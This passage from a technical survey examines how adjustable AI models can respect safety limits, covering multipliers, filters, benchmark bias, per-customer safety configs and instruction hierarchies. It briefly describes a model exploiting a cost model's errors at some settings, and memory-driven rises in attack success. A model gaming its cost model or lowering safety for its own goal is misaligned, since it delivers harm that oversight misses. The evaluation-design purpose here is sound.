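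| Model conditioned on w and τ | Average cost within τ if the model matches the best policy everywhere | Training across all weights and budgets |
| Output filter | A limit on delivered harm if the filter misses little | Refusals, mostly at the riskiest settings |

If harmlessness is one more weight, a user can set it to zero, which raises A's probability to 67%. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) show that a nonzero weight can also be unreliable. They learned a reward from the preferences of simulated users who had different goals but all avoided unsafe actions, then added it to the reward for a new task. Across six simulated control tasks and weights from 0.1 to 1, the average normalized cost was 0.35, compared with 0.02 for their own method, in which a controller chooses among behaviours learned from the same preferences.

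### Why a minimum weight is not a cost limit

Suppose an operator requires a weight of at least 0.3 on harmlessness. The user can put the remaining 0.7 on detail, and A's probability is then 50%. To keep A's probability at or below 20% at every setting, the operator has to raise the minimum to about 0.88. The user then controls 0.12 of the weight and can move the average detail only between 0.68 and 0.82, compared with 0.32 to 0.98 when $\lambda$ follows the weights.

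Even a minimum weight of 0.88 is right only for these rewards, this reference model and this $\beta$. If a developer installs a new detail reward model whose scores are twice as large, A's probability at the same minimum rises to 23%. The minimum weight sets the lowest penalty per unit of harm, but the amount of harm still depends on how much reward the model gains by causing it.

### Setting the penalty for every user

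Using the largest required $\lambda$ at every setting guarantees the limit for an ideal policy, because the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. But the setting that requires the largest $\lambda$ may not be an extreme one. Suppose the harmful answer instead scores 1.5 on both detail and brevity, while each safe answer scores 2 on one and 0 on the other. The required $\lambda$ is then 0.76 at either extreme and 1.19 at equal weights. An operator who checked only the extremes would choose 0.76, and the policy would give the harmful answer 28% of the time at equal weights.

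Pandit and colleagues' one-sided penalty, which applies only to average cost above the budget, could remove the excess caution. With any multiplier above 2.07, the best policy in the original example gives A exactly 20% of the time at equal weights and keeps the full 0.70 of detail. Training must measure the average cost separately at each setting, because if the settings are pooled, cautious ones can offset risky ones. A pooled limit over the five settings in the table leads to a single $\lambda$ of about 1.07, which gives an average cost of 0.20 but a cost of 0.41 at full weight on detail.

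Recomputing $\lambda$ for each $w$ gives the exact solution for an ideal policy. The developer can reuse the stored scores, combine the rewards using the new weights, and minimize the dual function again. The result is only approximate when used to steer individual tokens, as in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The estimate is also less reliable at extreme weights, where a few stored responses can dominate it.

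*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to allow for such errors. Its offline method, MOPO, maximizes one main objective and requires the others to stay above thresholds. To be cautious, MOPO reweights the data slightly to make each estimated score as low as possible, and applies the threshold to that lowest estimate. The equivalent for a cost would be to constrain its highest plausible value at each $w$. MOPO itself takes no weights from users, and Agnihotri and colleagues question what a setting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean.

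An operator could also add a limit to an existing adjustable model by hiding the harmlessness weight from users and setting it from a table of $\lambda(w)$. Converting $\lambda(w)$ to the model's weights is easy to get wrong. If the weights must sum to one, a weight of 1 on detail and a penalty of 2.07 become 0.33 and 0.67. This divides the rewards and the penalty by 3.07, so $\beta$ must be divided by 3.07 too. If $\beta$ stays at 1, A's probability is 29%.

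A stronger theoretical guarantee exists for small environments where every state and action can be listed. PF-CSTRL, an algorithm by Li, Shu and colleagues, explores without knowing anyone's preferences, then computes a safe policy for any preference stated later, without further exploration. With high probability, every policy it runs while exploring also meets the limits on expected cost. It has to start from a policy already known to be safe, with known costs. If neither the policy nor its costs are known, a variant learns them while keeping the total violation bounded. The method tracks every combination of state and action, which is impossible for text.

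Conditioning one model on both $w$ and $\tau$ avoids any calculation at the time of use. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CoMOGA, a method that trains a model conditioned on $w$ alone. At each step, CoMOGA computes a constrained update for each sampled preference, then trains one universal policy to match all the updated policies by minimizing a KL divergence. Even a small mismatch can matter, because by Pinsker's inequality a KL divergence of 0.02 at some setting allows the average of a cost between 0 and 1 to rise by as much as 0.1, which is half the budget in the example. An average over many settings could easily hide such an error. Adding $\tau$ as an input brings in the problem found in CDT's tests, where a policy that was only given the cost limit exceeded it on every task.

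### Filtering the answers

*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, suggests combining them with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. It also suggests building global safety constraints into training. A filter works with any adjustable model, and users cannot weaken it by changing the trade-off weights.

The amount of harm that reaches users still depends on the weights. In the example without a penalty, with full weight on detail, a filter that catches 80% of harmful answers lets A through on 13% of requests, which is within the limit. But it also replaces 53% of all answers with refusals, compared with 9% at full weight on brevity, so the doctor who asks for the most detail gets a refusal more often than an answer. If the system draws a new answer instead of refusing, each draw gives the filter another chance to miss A, and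 A makes up 28% of the delivered answers.

Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk's thresholds over a wide range of budgets, but only on answers from one fixed model. An adjustable model produces different answers at each $w$, so thresholds calibrated at one setting are not guaranteed to hold at another.

### Benchmarks that reward unsafe extremes

Like span, other common measures can give a model a higher score for becoming less safe. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the user asks which animals they can hunt for fun. With all the weight on harmlessness, MAESTRO's model refuses. At equal weights, it lists animals and tells the user to check local laws and get a licence. With no weight on harmlessness, it adds elk, moose and bear to the list and drops that advice.

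The last answer is not very dangerous, and the refusal is arguably the worst of the three. But Lee and colleagues also run the zero-harmlessness setting on BeaverTails, where they describe the prompts as "genuinely harmful" and consider refusal correct. That setting puts all of the inner product's weight on helpfulness, so a correct refusal lowers the score. The "trade-off steerable" benchmarks proposed by Sorensen and colleagues would have the same flaw if they included a trade-off with no weight on harmlessness.

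Hypervolume has a similar bias. Suppose a model scores (2, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2) on harmlessness and helpfulness at three settings. With the reference point at (−2, −2), its hypervolume is 11. A second model has the same first two scores, but a safety limit keeps it at (1, 1) at the last setting, so its hypervolume is 10. The benchmark ranks the safer model lower because the limit prevents it from gaining helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness.

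A simple correction is to count only results within the safety limit. If the limit requires a harmlessness score of at least 0, both models have a hypervolume of 10.

### Who sets the weights and the budget

Because $w$ and $\tau$ are separate inputs, different people can control them. Users usually know best how much detail they want. They can also reasonably judge risks that they alone bear, but they have no special authority over harm to others.

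*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that lets the user change a car's driving style but not its penalty for collision risk. The user describes the change, a language model adjusts the weights in the car's planner, and the user approves the change before it takes effect. The collision penalty is a very large, fixed weight that applies to any path whose collision probability exceeds a threshold.

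Deciding what the limit should be is harder. Lin and Brown consider people who agree on how harmful each outcome is but tolerate different amounts of harm. Such a group unanimously rejects only what exceeds its most permissive member's limit. If three people would accept average costs of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, all three object only once the cost exceeds 0.3, six times the most cautious person's limit. Lin and Brown discuss this case as an extension but did not test it, since their simulated users all avoided the same unsafe actions. It is still a good reason not to infer everyone's limit from what a group agrees to reject.

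One alternative is to apply the lowest limit that the provider, the operator or the user sets. Any of them could then make the model more cautious, but not less cautious than the others require. *SafeCRS* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, shows why some people would want a stricter limit. Horror films may suit most adults but not a child or someone with a history of trauma, whereas existing safety training usually applies the same standard to everyone.

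The lowest-limit rule is too strict for some professionals. *Palette* (2026) describes authorized exceptions, which are requests that break the general safety rules but are legitimate in a particular user's work. For example, a hospital might authorize its toxicologists to ask about lethal doses without allowing a chatbot for patients to answer the same question. Universal harms remain forbidden to everyone, and a user's own restrictions can rule out requests that are normally fine.

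These cases suggest using several costs instead of one. A provider could fix the budget for harm to third parties, an operator could adjust the budget for specialist information, and users could tighten the budget for their own sensitivities. Li, Ju and Shroff's formulation allows several constraints, each with its own multiplier. All the multipliers depend on $w$ and on one another.

Software can also change the trade-off without anyone asking. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested agents that remember earlier conversations. Across several base models, harmless memories made attacks succeed more often in most categories of harm. The drop in safety was large for two systems that store detailed episodes and smallest for one that stores more abstract memories. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) let a learned network choose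 the weights. In their simulated world, the network shifts priority between energy, achievement and safety to help an agent survive longer. If safety is only one of the weights, such a network will lower it whenever that serves its main goal.

Changing the weights during a conversation can also break a safety limit that each policy meets on its own. Lin and Brown give an example with two policies and a limit of 1 on total cost. The first policy incurs a cost of 1 at the first step, and the second incurs a cost of 1 at the second step. Each meets the limit, but using the first policy for the first step and the second for the second step incurs a total cost of 2. A user who changes the weights between turns could exceed the limit this way by accident. Keeping one policy for the whole episode restores the limit but prevents the user from changing the trade-off partway through. A running cost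 budget for the conversation would be less restrictive.

### A test on hybrid trucks

In *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) ran much of the relevant experiment in vehicle control. They trained one policy to manage the engine and battery of a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle. Its input includes weights on six costs, such as fuel, battery wear and exhaust emissions. Whatever the weights, the battery must end each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. They tested 32 weightings on six drive cycles (patterns of driving over a trip), including the four used in training.

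In the run presented in detail, all 32 weightings met the limit on all six cycles. Over ten runs, an average of at least 31.6 weightings met it on each of three training cycles, but only 23.2 did on the fourth. On the two new cycles, the averages were 28.5 and 26.7. A fixed limit can therefore hold under large changes in the weights, but not reliably, even when the constraint is measured exactly.

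Performance during training predicted these results poorly. Late in training, a competing method met the limit on 99.9% of trips, compared with 99.7% for Rownak and colleagues' method. But on one of the new cycles, the competing method met the limit at only 5.1 of the 32 weightings. Both methods choose actions partly at random during training but not in the test, and Rownak and colleagues prove that meeting the limit in one case doesn't guarantee meeting it in the other.

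A language model that meets a safety limit when it samples its answers can break that limit when it always gives the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer 20% of the time and each of eight safe answers 10% of the time. When it samples its answers, it meets a limit of 20% harmful answers. If a developer switches to always giving the most probable answer, the model gives the harmful one every time.

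Rownak and colleagues use one multiplier per training cycle, shared by all weightings, and never let it fall below a set minimum. They prove that if this minimum exceeds the $\lambda$ that a given $w$ requires, the best policy for the penalized problem meets the limit. The proof works because their penalty applies only to the amount by which a trip misses the permitted range, much like the one-sided penalty above. But they set the minimum at 30% of a chosen cap without calculating the required $\lambda$. Varying the minimum from 5% to 75% of the cap did not change whether the final equal-weights policy met the limit on every cycle, so the theorem may not explain the method's success.

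Another of their results applies to LambdaMix, which divides each objective's scores by their standard deviation before weighting them. If the standard deviations are $s_i$, the effective weights are proportional to $w_i/s_i$. With standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, equal weights act like 0.2 and 0.8. The standard deviations change during training, so the effective weights do too. Dividing by them also changes the size of the rewards relative to the safety penalty, so the same $\lambda$ no longer has the same effect. Rownak and colleagues avoid both problems by adding the weighted objectives and the penalty first, then normalizing the total. This suits costs that are already on a common scale, but language model rewards usually are not, so a developer would have to rescale them once, by fixed amounts, before training.

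### An experiment for language models

Li, Ju and Shroff's experiments use one reward and one cost, so they never vary $w$. LARA's tests vary the budget with a single reward, and MAESTRO's vary the weights without a limit. A test of the joint claim would need to do both:

1. Choose three objectives and a cost, with at least one objective that favours harmful answers. Run an unconstrained adjustable model first. If it stays within the budget at every setting, the test is too easy.
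2. Build the constrained systems to compare, including one that uses the largest $\lambda$ at every setting. Train separate constrained models at about ten settings to show what is achievable.
3. Test each system at weights in steps of 0.05, which gives 231 settings, and at several values of $\tau$. Leave most of the settings out of training and calibration.
4. Use new prompts: ordinary questions, jailbreaks, and questions where useful detail and dangerous detail are close together.
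5. Score the answers with cost models that played no part in training or calibration. Have people label a sample, with extra labels at the settings that look worst.
6. Repeat the test with sampled answers and with the most probable answer, and with and without stored memories about the user.

The independent cost models are essential because the language model can exploit different errors in the original cost model at each setting. With all the weight on detail, it may write harmful details that the original cost model misses and that never appear when it is set to brevity.

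Testing many settings also takes more data than testing one. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers and the true rate is 3% at every setting. For a single setting, about 200 prompts are typically enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. Showing this for all 231 settings at once, with a standard correction for multiple tests, takes about 900 prompts per setting, or roughly 208,000 answers for each system and budget. Evaluators could then search between the grid points for worse settings and use fresh prompts to confirm any they find.

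Evaluations should mainly report the highest average cost at any setting and the share of settings that exceed the limit. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires models in training to refuse every unsafe prompt in a distribution with a probability above a threshold, which is stricter than limiting the average. A comparable measure for adjustable models is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer at one or more settings, since a user who gets a refusal can change the setting and ask again.

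The experiment must also measure the rewards and how well they follow the weights. The most informative comparison is with the system that uses the largest $\lambda$ everywhere. If a more complex design meets the limit but earns no more reward than this system, adapting the penalty to each user has not helped. If it earns more reward but a few settings exceed the limit on new prompts, the operator could withdraw those settings or tighten the budget. The operator would then need to repeat the test on prompts that were not used to make that decision.

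## Written instructions and provider rules as the means of control

Users of a deployed assistant rarely see a preference weight. The hospital doctor asks for the full mechanism, and the frightened patient asks for a short answer. A developer at the hospital writes standing rules into the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. The company behind the model adds rules that neither the users nor the developer can change. Written instructions therefore have to serve the functions of both $w$ and $\tau$.

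### Safety rules that change with the customer

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a different set of safety rules for each customer. In their framework, CoSA, a customer writes a safety config, a plain-language description of what the model may produce. A game company's config allows slurs, threats and bloody fights but no severed limbs. A config for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions forbids alcohol in stories. The provider reviews the config, edits it if necessary and puts it in the system prompt. The customer's users can access the model only with that config in place.

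Their training method, CoSAlign, has five steps:

1. Sort the training prompts into eight categories of risk, such as violence and privacy violation.
2. Pair each prompt with four configs that allow different categories, so that the same request is acceptable under some configs and not under others.
3. Generate responses with ordinary models and with versions fine-tuned to refuse far less.
4. Give each response an error score: a small error for each risk that the config allows, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each risk that the config forbids.
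5. Fine-tune the model on responses without forbidden content, then use DPO on pairs in which such a response beats one with a larger error.

Suppose the possible error scores are 0.1, 1 and 3, with lower scores preferred, and a user wants a villain's threatening speech. Under a configuration that allows violence, a violent speech scores 0.1 and a refusal scores 1, so the speech is preferred. Under a configuration that forbids violence, the speech scores 3, so the refusal is preferred. The preference weights in MO-ODPO likewise determine which response the model should prefer.

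Eight categories give 256 possible combinations, and ten sentence templates turn these into 2,560 configs. One combination allows all eight categories. In the error scores, no content counts as forbidden under every config, so any limit that applies to all customers depends mainly on the provider's review.

To measure control, Zhang and colleagues give each response a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1, and a compliance score $f$ of 1 if it follows the config and −1 otherwise. The CoSA-Score is the average of $h \times f$. (The published formula sums the products for each config, but the reported scores are too small to be sums.) Helpful answers raise the score if they follow the config and lower it if they don't, while refusals add nothing.

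The larger of their two tests had 3,200 prompts and eight configs, with GPT-4o as judge. Three of the configs involved weapons, drugs or sexual content, which Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Score, seen configs | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score, unseen configs | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
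| Config in prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |
| CoSAlign, filtering its own answers | 0.368 | 45.5% | 3.0% | 0.274 | 36.6% | 4.0% |

Without special training, written rules had little useful effect. Adding them to the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples as well lowered it to 0.222. General skill at following instructions wasn't enough either. A version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed did almost as well as the original on a general conversation benchmark, but 24% of its answers under the seen configs were helpful but broke the rules.

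CoSAlign generalized fairly well to unseen configs. It scored about twice as high on them as the model prompted with examples, though it broke the rules more often than under the configs it had trained on. The unseen configs named new risks but were still lists of allowed categories.

A smaller benchmark, CoSApien, tests more realistic rules. Professional safety testers drafted its five detailed configs, including the game company's, and each has 40 prompts. Human judges gave CoSAlign a score of 0.597. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had people replace every unsafe answer from a different version of Llama with a refusal, which gave 0.580. CoSAlign scored higher even though 16 of its 200 answers (8%) were helpful but unsafe and the other system had none.

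The CoSA-Score has the weakness of any weighted sum, because each fully helpful answer that follows the rules offsets one that breaks them. The same problem appears in the table, where filtering makes the model safer but lowers its score. For GPT-4o, the fine-tuning stage of CoSAlign raised the score from 0.264 to 0.361 on seen configs, while helpful violations rose from 0.8% to 13.3%. A customer with a strict limit on violations would probably reject the higher-scoring model.

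CoSAlign was especially prone to errors when a config allowed only part of a request. In one example for the game company, the user asks for two parallel scenes between friends, a duel with wooden swords and a sex scene. A good answer includes the duel and leaves out the sex scene. Only 21 of the 200 prompts were of this type, too few to measure the problem well.

### Asking for one change and getting two

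A model can follow every rule and still respond badly to a request for more detail. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and checked whether the requested qualities changed by the right amount while the others stayed the same. They measured reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length with fixed formulas, such as a word count, so a judge's errors could not affect the results.

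They rescaled each quality to run from 0 to 1. If $d$ is the requested change and $m$ the actual one, each a list of four numbers, then

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|(d-m)\cdot d|}{\|d\|^2},\qquad \text{side effects}=\frac{\|m_\perp\|}{\|m\|}$$

where $m_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to the request. Miscalibration measures how far the model overshoots or falls short, as a share of the requested change. Side effects are the share of the model's movement that nobody asked for. The overall steering error is the distance $\|d-m\|$.

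Suppose the doctor wants a warfarin leaflet to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal. The model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, side effects are 0.3/0.42 = 0.71, and the steering error is 0.32.

The main test had 2,048 requests, each for a change in three of the four qualities. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The models included GPT models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, Llama models from 3 to 3.3, Qwen3, and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

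Larger models were better at judging how far to move. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B did best on side effects, with a median of 0.718, about the same as in the leaflet example. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing the qualities of the text at random.

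Some side effects arose because certain qualities usually go together. When Llama-3.3-70B made a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal too. Its steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. These results cover models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

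More specific prompts that omitted an instruction to change nothing else cut Llama-3.1-8B's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but its side effects stayed severe under every prompting strategy. Picking the best of four attempts gave the model a steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 on a single attempt. Further attempts brought slow gains, and each doubling cut the median error by at most 0.031.

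Chang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. The mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, while mean side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The initial side-effect figure was misleadingly low because, before this training, the model copied the text unchanged for 13% of requests, and unchanged text has no side effects.

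They also found that training almost closed the gap in side effects between requests that moved the two qualities together and requests that moved them apart, which they took as a sign of more independent control. However, the gap closed mainly because side effects on the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while side effects on the harder requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

Chang and colleagues did not measure whether caution also changes without anyone asking, which is the important question for safety. If detailed answers in the training data tend to contain fewer warnings, a request for detail could reduce caution, just as a request for difficulty increased formality.

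### Which rules a user can change

Providers try to prevent this by ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority:

| Level | What it contains | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Bans on severe harms, such as helping to build biological weapons | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or age group | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
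| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds an application | Root and system rules |
| User | Users' requests, and defaults such as truthfulness | Higher levels; for defaults, also an explicit request |
| Guideline | Defaults for tone and style | Any higher instruction, even an implied one |

A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly switches off the guideline against swearing, but changing a default such as truthfulness takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults should not drift with the mood of a conversation.

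The table describes the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, which reorganizes the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this version drops most of the detailed style guidance and explains how the model should use memories and other context to understand what a user wants.

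Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. However, one rule moved from root to user level, so users can now explicitly override it, though the practical difference may be small. The rule tells a model acting on a user's behalf to control and report unwanted side effects, such as deleted files. Providers can change the limits in a rule document by editing it.

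A ranking of this kind is stricter than a safety budget. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *General Alignment Has Hit a Ceiling; Edge Alignment Must Be Taken Seriously*, argue that safety should take strict priority over helpfulness, and they cite Safe RLHF as a way to do this. But Safe RLHF limits average cost, so the model can still trade a little harm for reward. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and another has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.01. Strict priority selects the first, while a budget of 0.05 allows the second.

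Under strict priority, a model can still answer the allowed part of a request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Model Spec changed its refusal style in September 2025 to "safe completion", which aims to give the most helpful answer that the safety policy permits. For the game company, the model would write the duel and say that the other scene is not available. Safe completion resembles constrained optimization, with a written policy in place of a numerical cost limit. It relies on the model's ability to separate the allowed part of a request from the forbidden part, which CoSApien's mixed requests test.

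Anthropic has fewer fixed rules than OpenAI and leaves more to the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic explains that its hard constraints make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a rule can fit badly in a situation its writers did not foresee. Because more is left to judgement, the line between an adjustable default and a limit is less sharp than in OpenAI's ranking.

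### Settings for tone and effort

Users can also adjust some behaviour through product settings. Since at least January 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose a base style and tone and adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) added a slider for how much effort goes into a response, for subscribers on two paid plans.

These controls look like preference weights, but they may still be implemented through written instructions. OpenAI labelled a January 2026 change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality a "system prompt update", so written instructions set at least part of that personality. OpenAI has also committed not to let personalization in ChatGPT override anything above guideline level. A warmth setting should therefore change how the model tells the patient to see a doctor, but not whether it gives accurate advice.

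The same setting can give users different amounts of thinking time as a provider updates a model or when they switch models. In early 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for one model and unintentionally shortened the Extended time as well, so users got less thinking time without changing their setting. It restored the Extended time on February 4. The company warns that thinking time is not comparable across models, because it tunes each model separately.

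### How often models follow written rules

The most direct measurement from 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one conversation, the developer tells the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. Only a single haiku counts as compliant. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

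| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly follow the Model Spec better than GPT-4o did, although part of the increase reflects changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models. The ranking of the top models is less certain because each figure, based on 596 prompts, has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, and the model in first place is also the grader.

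The test weights a lapse in style and a violation of a root rule equally, so these figures do not mean that GPT-5.4 Thinking breaks a safety limit 13% of the time. The test also consists of simple everyday requests, so it gives little indication of how the models respond to someone trying to make them break a rule.

The suite averages fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to check any single limit. If a model passes all three prompts for a clause, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 prompts without a failure. Guo and Wolfe describe the suite as a low-resolution view and point to OpenAI's separate, more detailed tests of specific risks.

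OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. "Nothing can override a root rule" therefore describes what the model should do, and the rule makes violations less likely but still possible.

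### Words compared with weights

**Precision.** The prompts in Chang and colleagues' study could express only three sizes of change, whereas a weight can be set to 0.62 or 0.63. But the uneven steps between weights showed that an exact input does not guarantee an exact result. Luo and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, with a test that used four preferences per question. They also counted how often a judge scored the answer at least 3 out of 5 on all four.

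| Model | No preferences given | Preferences in prompt | Weighted decoding (MATO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 75% |

For the larger model, written instructions alone provided most of the benefit. However, the four preferences had equal weight, so the test did not measure how well either method can favour one preference by a stated amount, which is where weights should have their greatest advantage.

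**Range of requests.** Written instructions can express far more than numbers can. To state the game company's policy in numbers, a developer would need separate models to score slurs, threats, blood and severed limbs, and still could not easily write a condition such as "depending on the target audience". A config states all this in a paragraph. But models don't follow every written rule equally well, as CoSAlign's weaker results on unseen configs show.

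Written rules are easy to audit because anyone who can read them can object to them. Mowshowitz found the change to the side-effects rule by comparing two documents, which nobody could do with the parameters of two reward models. Yuval Shany similarly considers Anthropic's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency because it ranks priorities and gives examples of decisions, although many parts of it are broad principles (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

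A developer cannot tell how a model interprets a rule just by reading the rule. Guo and Wolfe gave their grader a short rubric for each prompt because its verdicts were more accurate with the rubric than with the Model Spec alone. With weights, the interpretation is explicit in that a developer can run the reward model on any answer and see the score, but the reason for the score remains hidden.

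**Strength of guarantee.** An explicit constraint can limit how often harm occurs, but written rules and weights do not. A user can also type instructions that compete with written rules, or with weights written into a prompt. Some models learn to rank instructions by their source, which makes it harder for a user to rewrite a safety config. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had this training but still followed safety configs poorly.

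A provider could combine the two by using the written rule to define the cost. A judge reads the config and the response and returns a cost of 1 if the response breaks the config and 0 if it doesn't, much as in the CoSA-Score. The budget $\tau$ is then the highest acceptable violation rate. With a budget of 5%, and counting only helpful violations, CoSAlign would fail on both seen and unseen configs in the table above, while the version that filters its own answers would pass on both, at 3.0% and 4.0%.

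Each config defines a different cost, so the penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the model within $\tau$ will differ between customers, just as it differs between preference weights. The provider could calculate the penalty during CoSA's review of each config, before the customer's users get access, by writing test prompts for the new rules and scoring a batch of responses. The calculation would be only as reliable as the judge, which would have to apply rules that are new to it.
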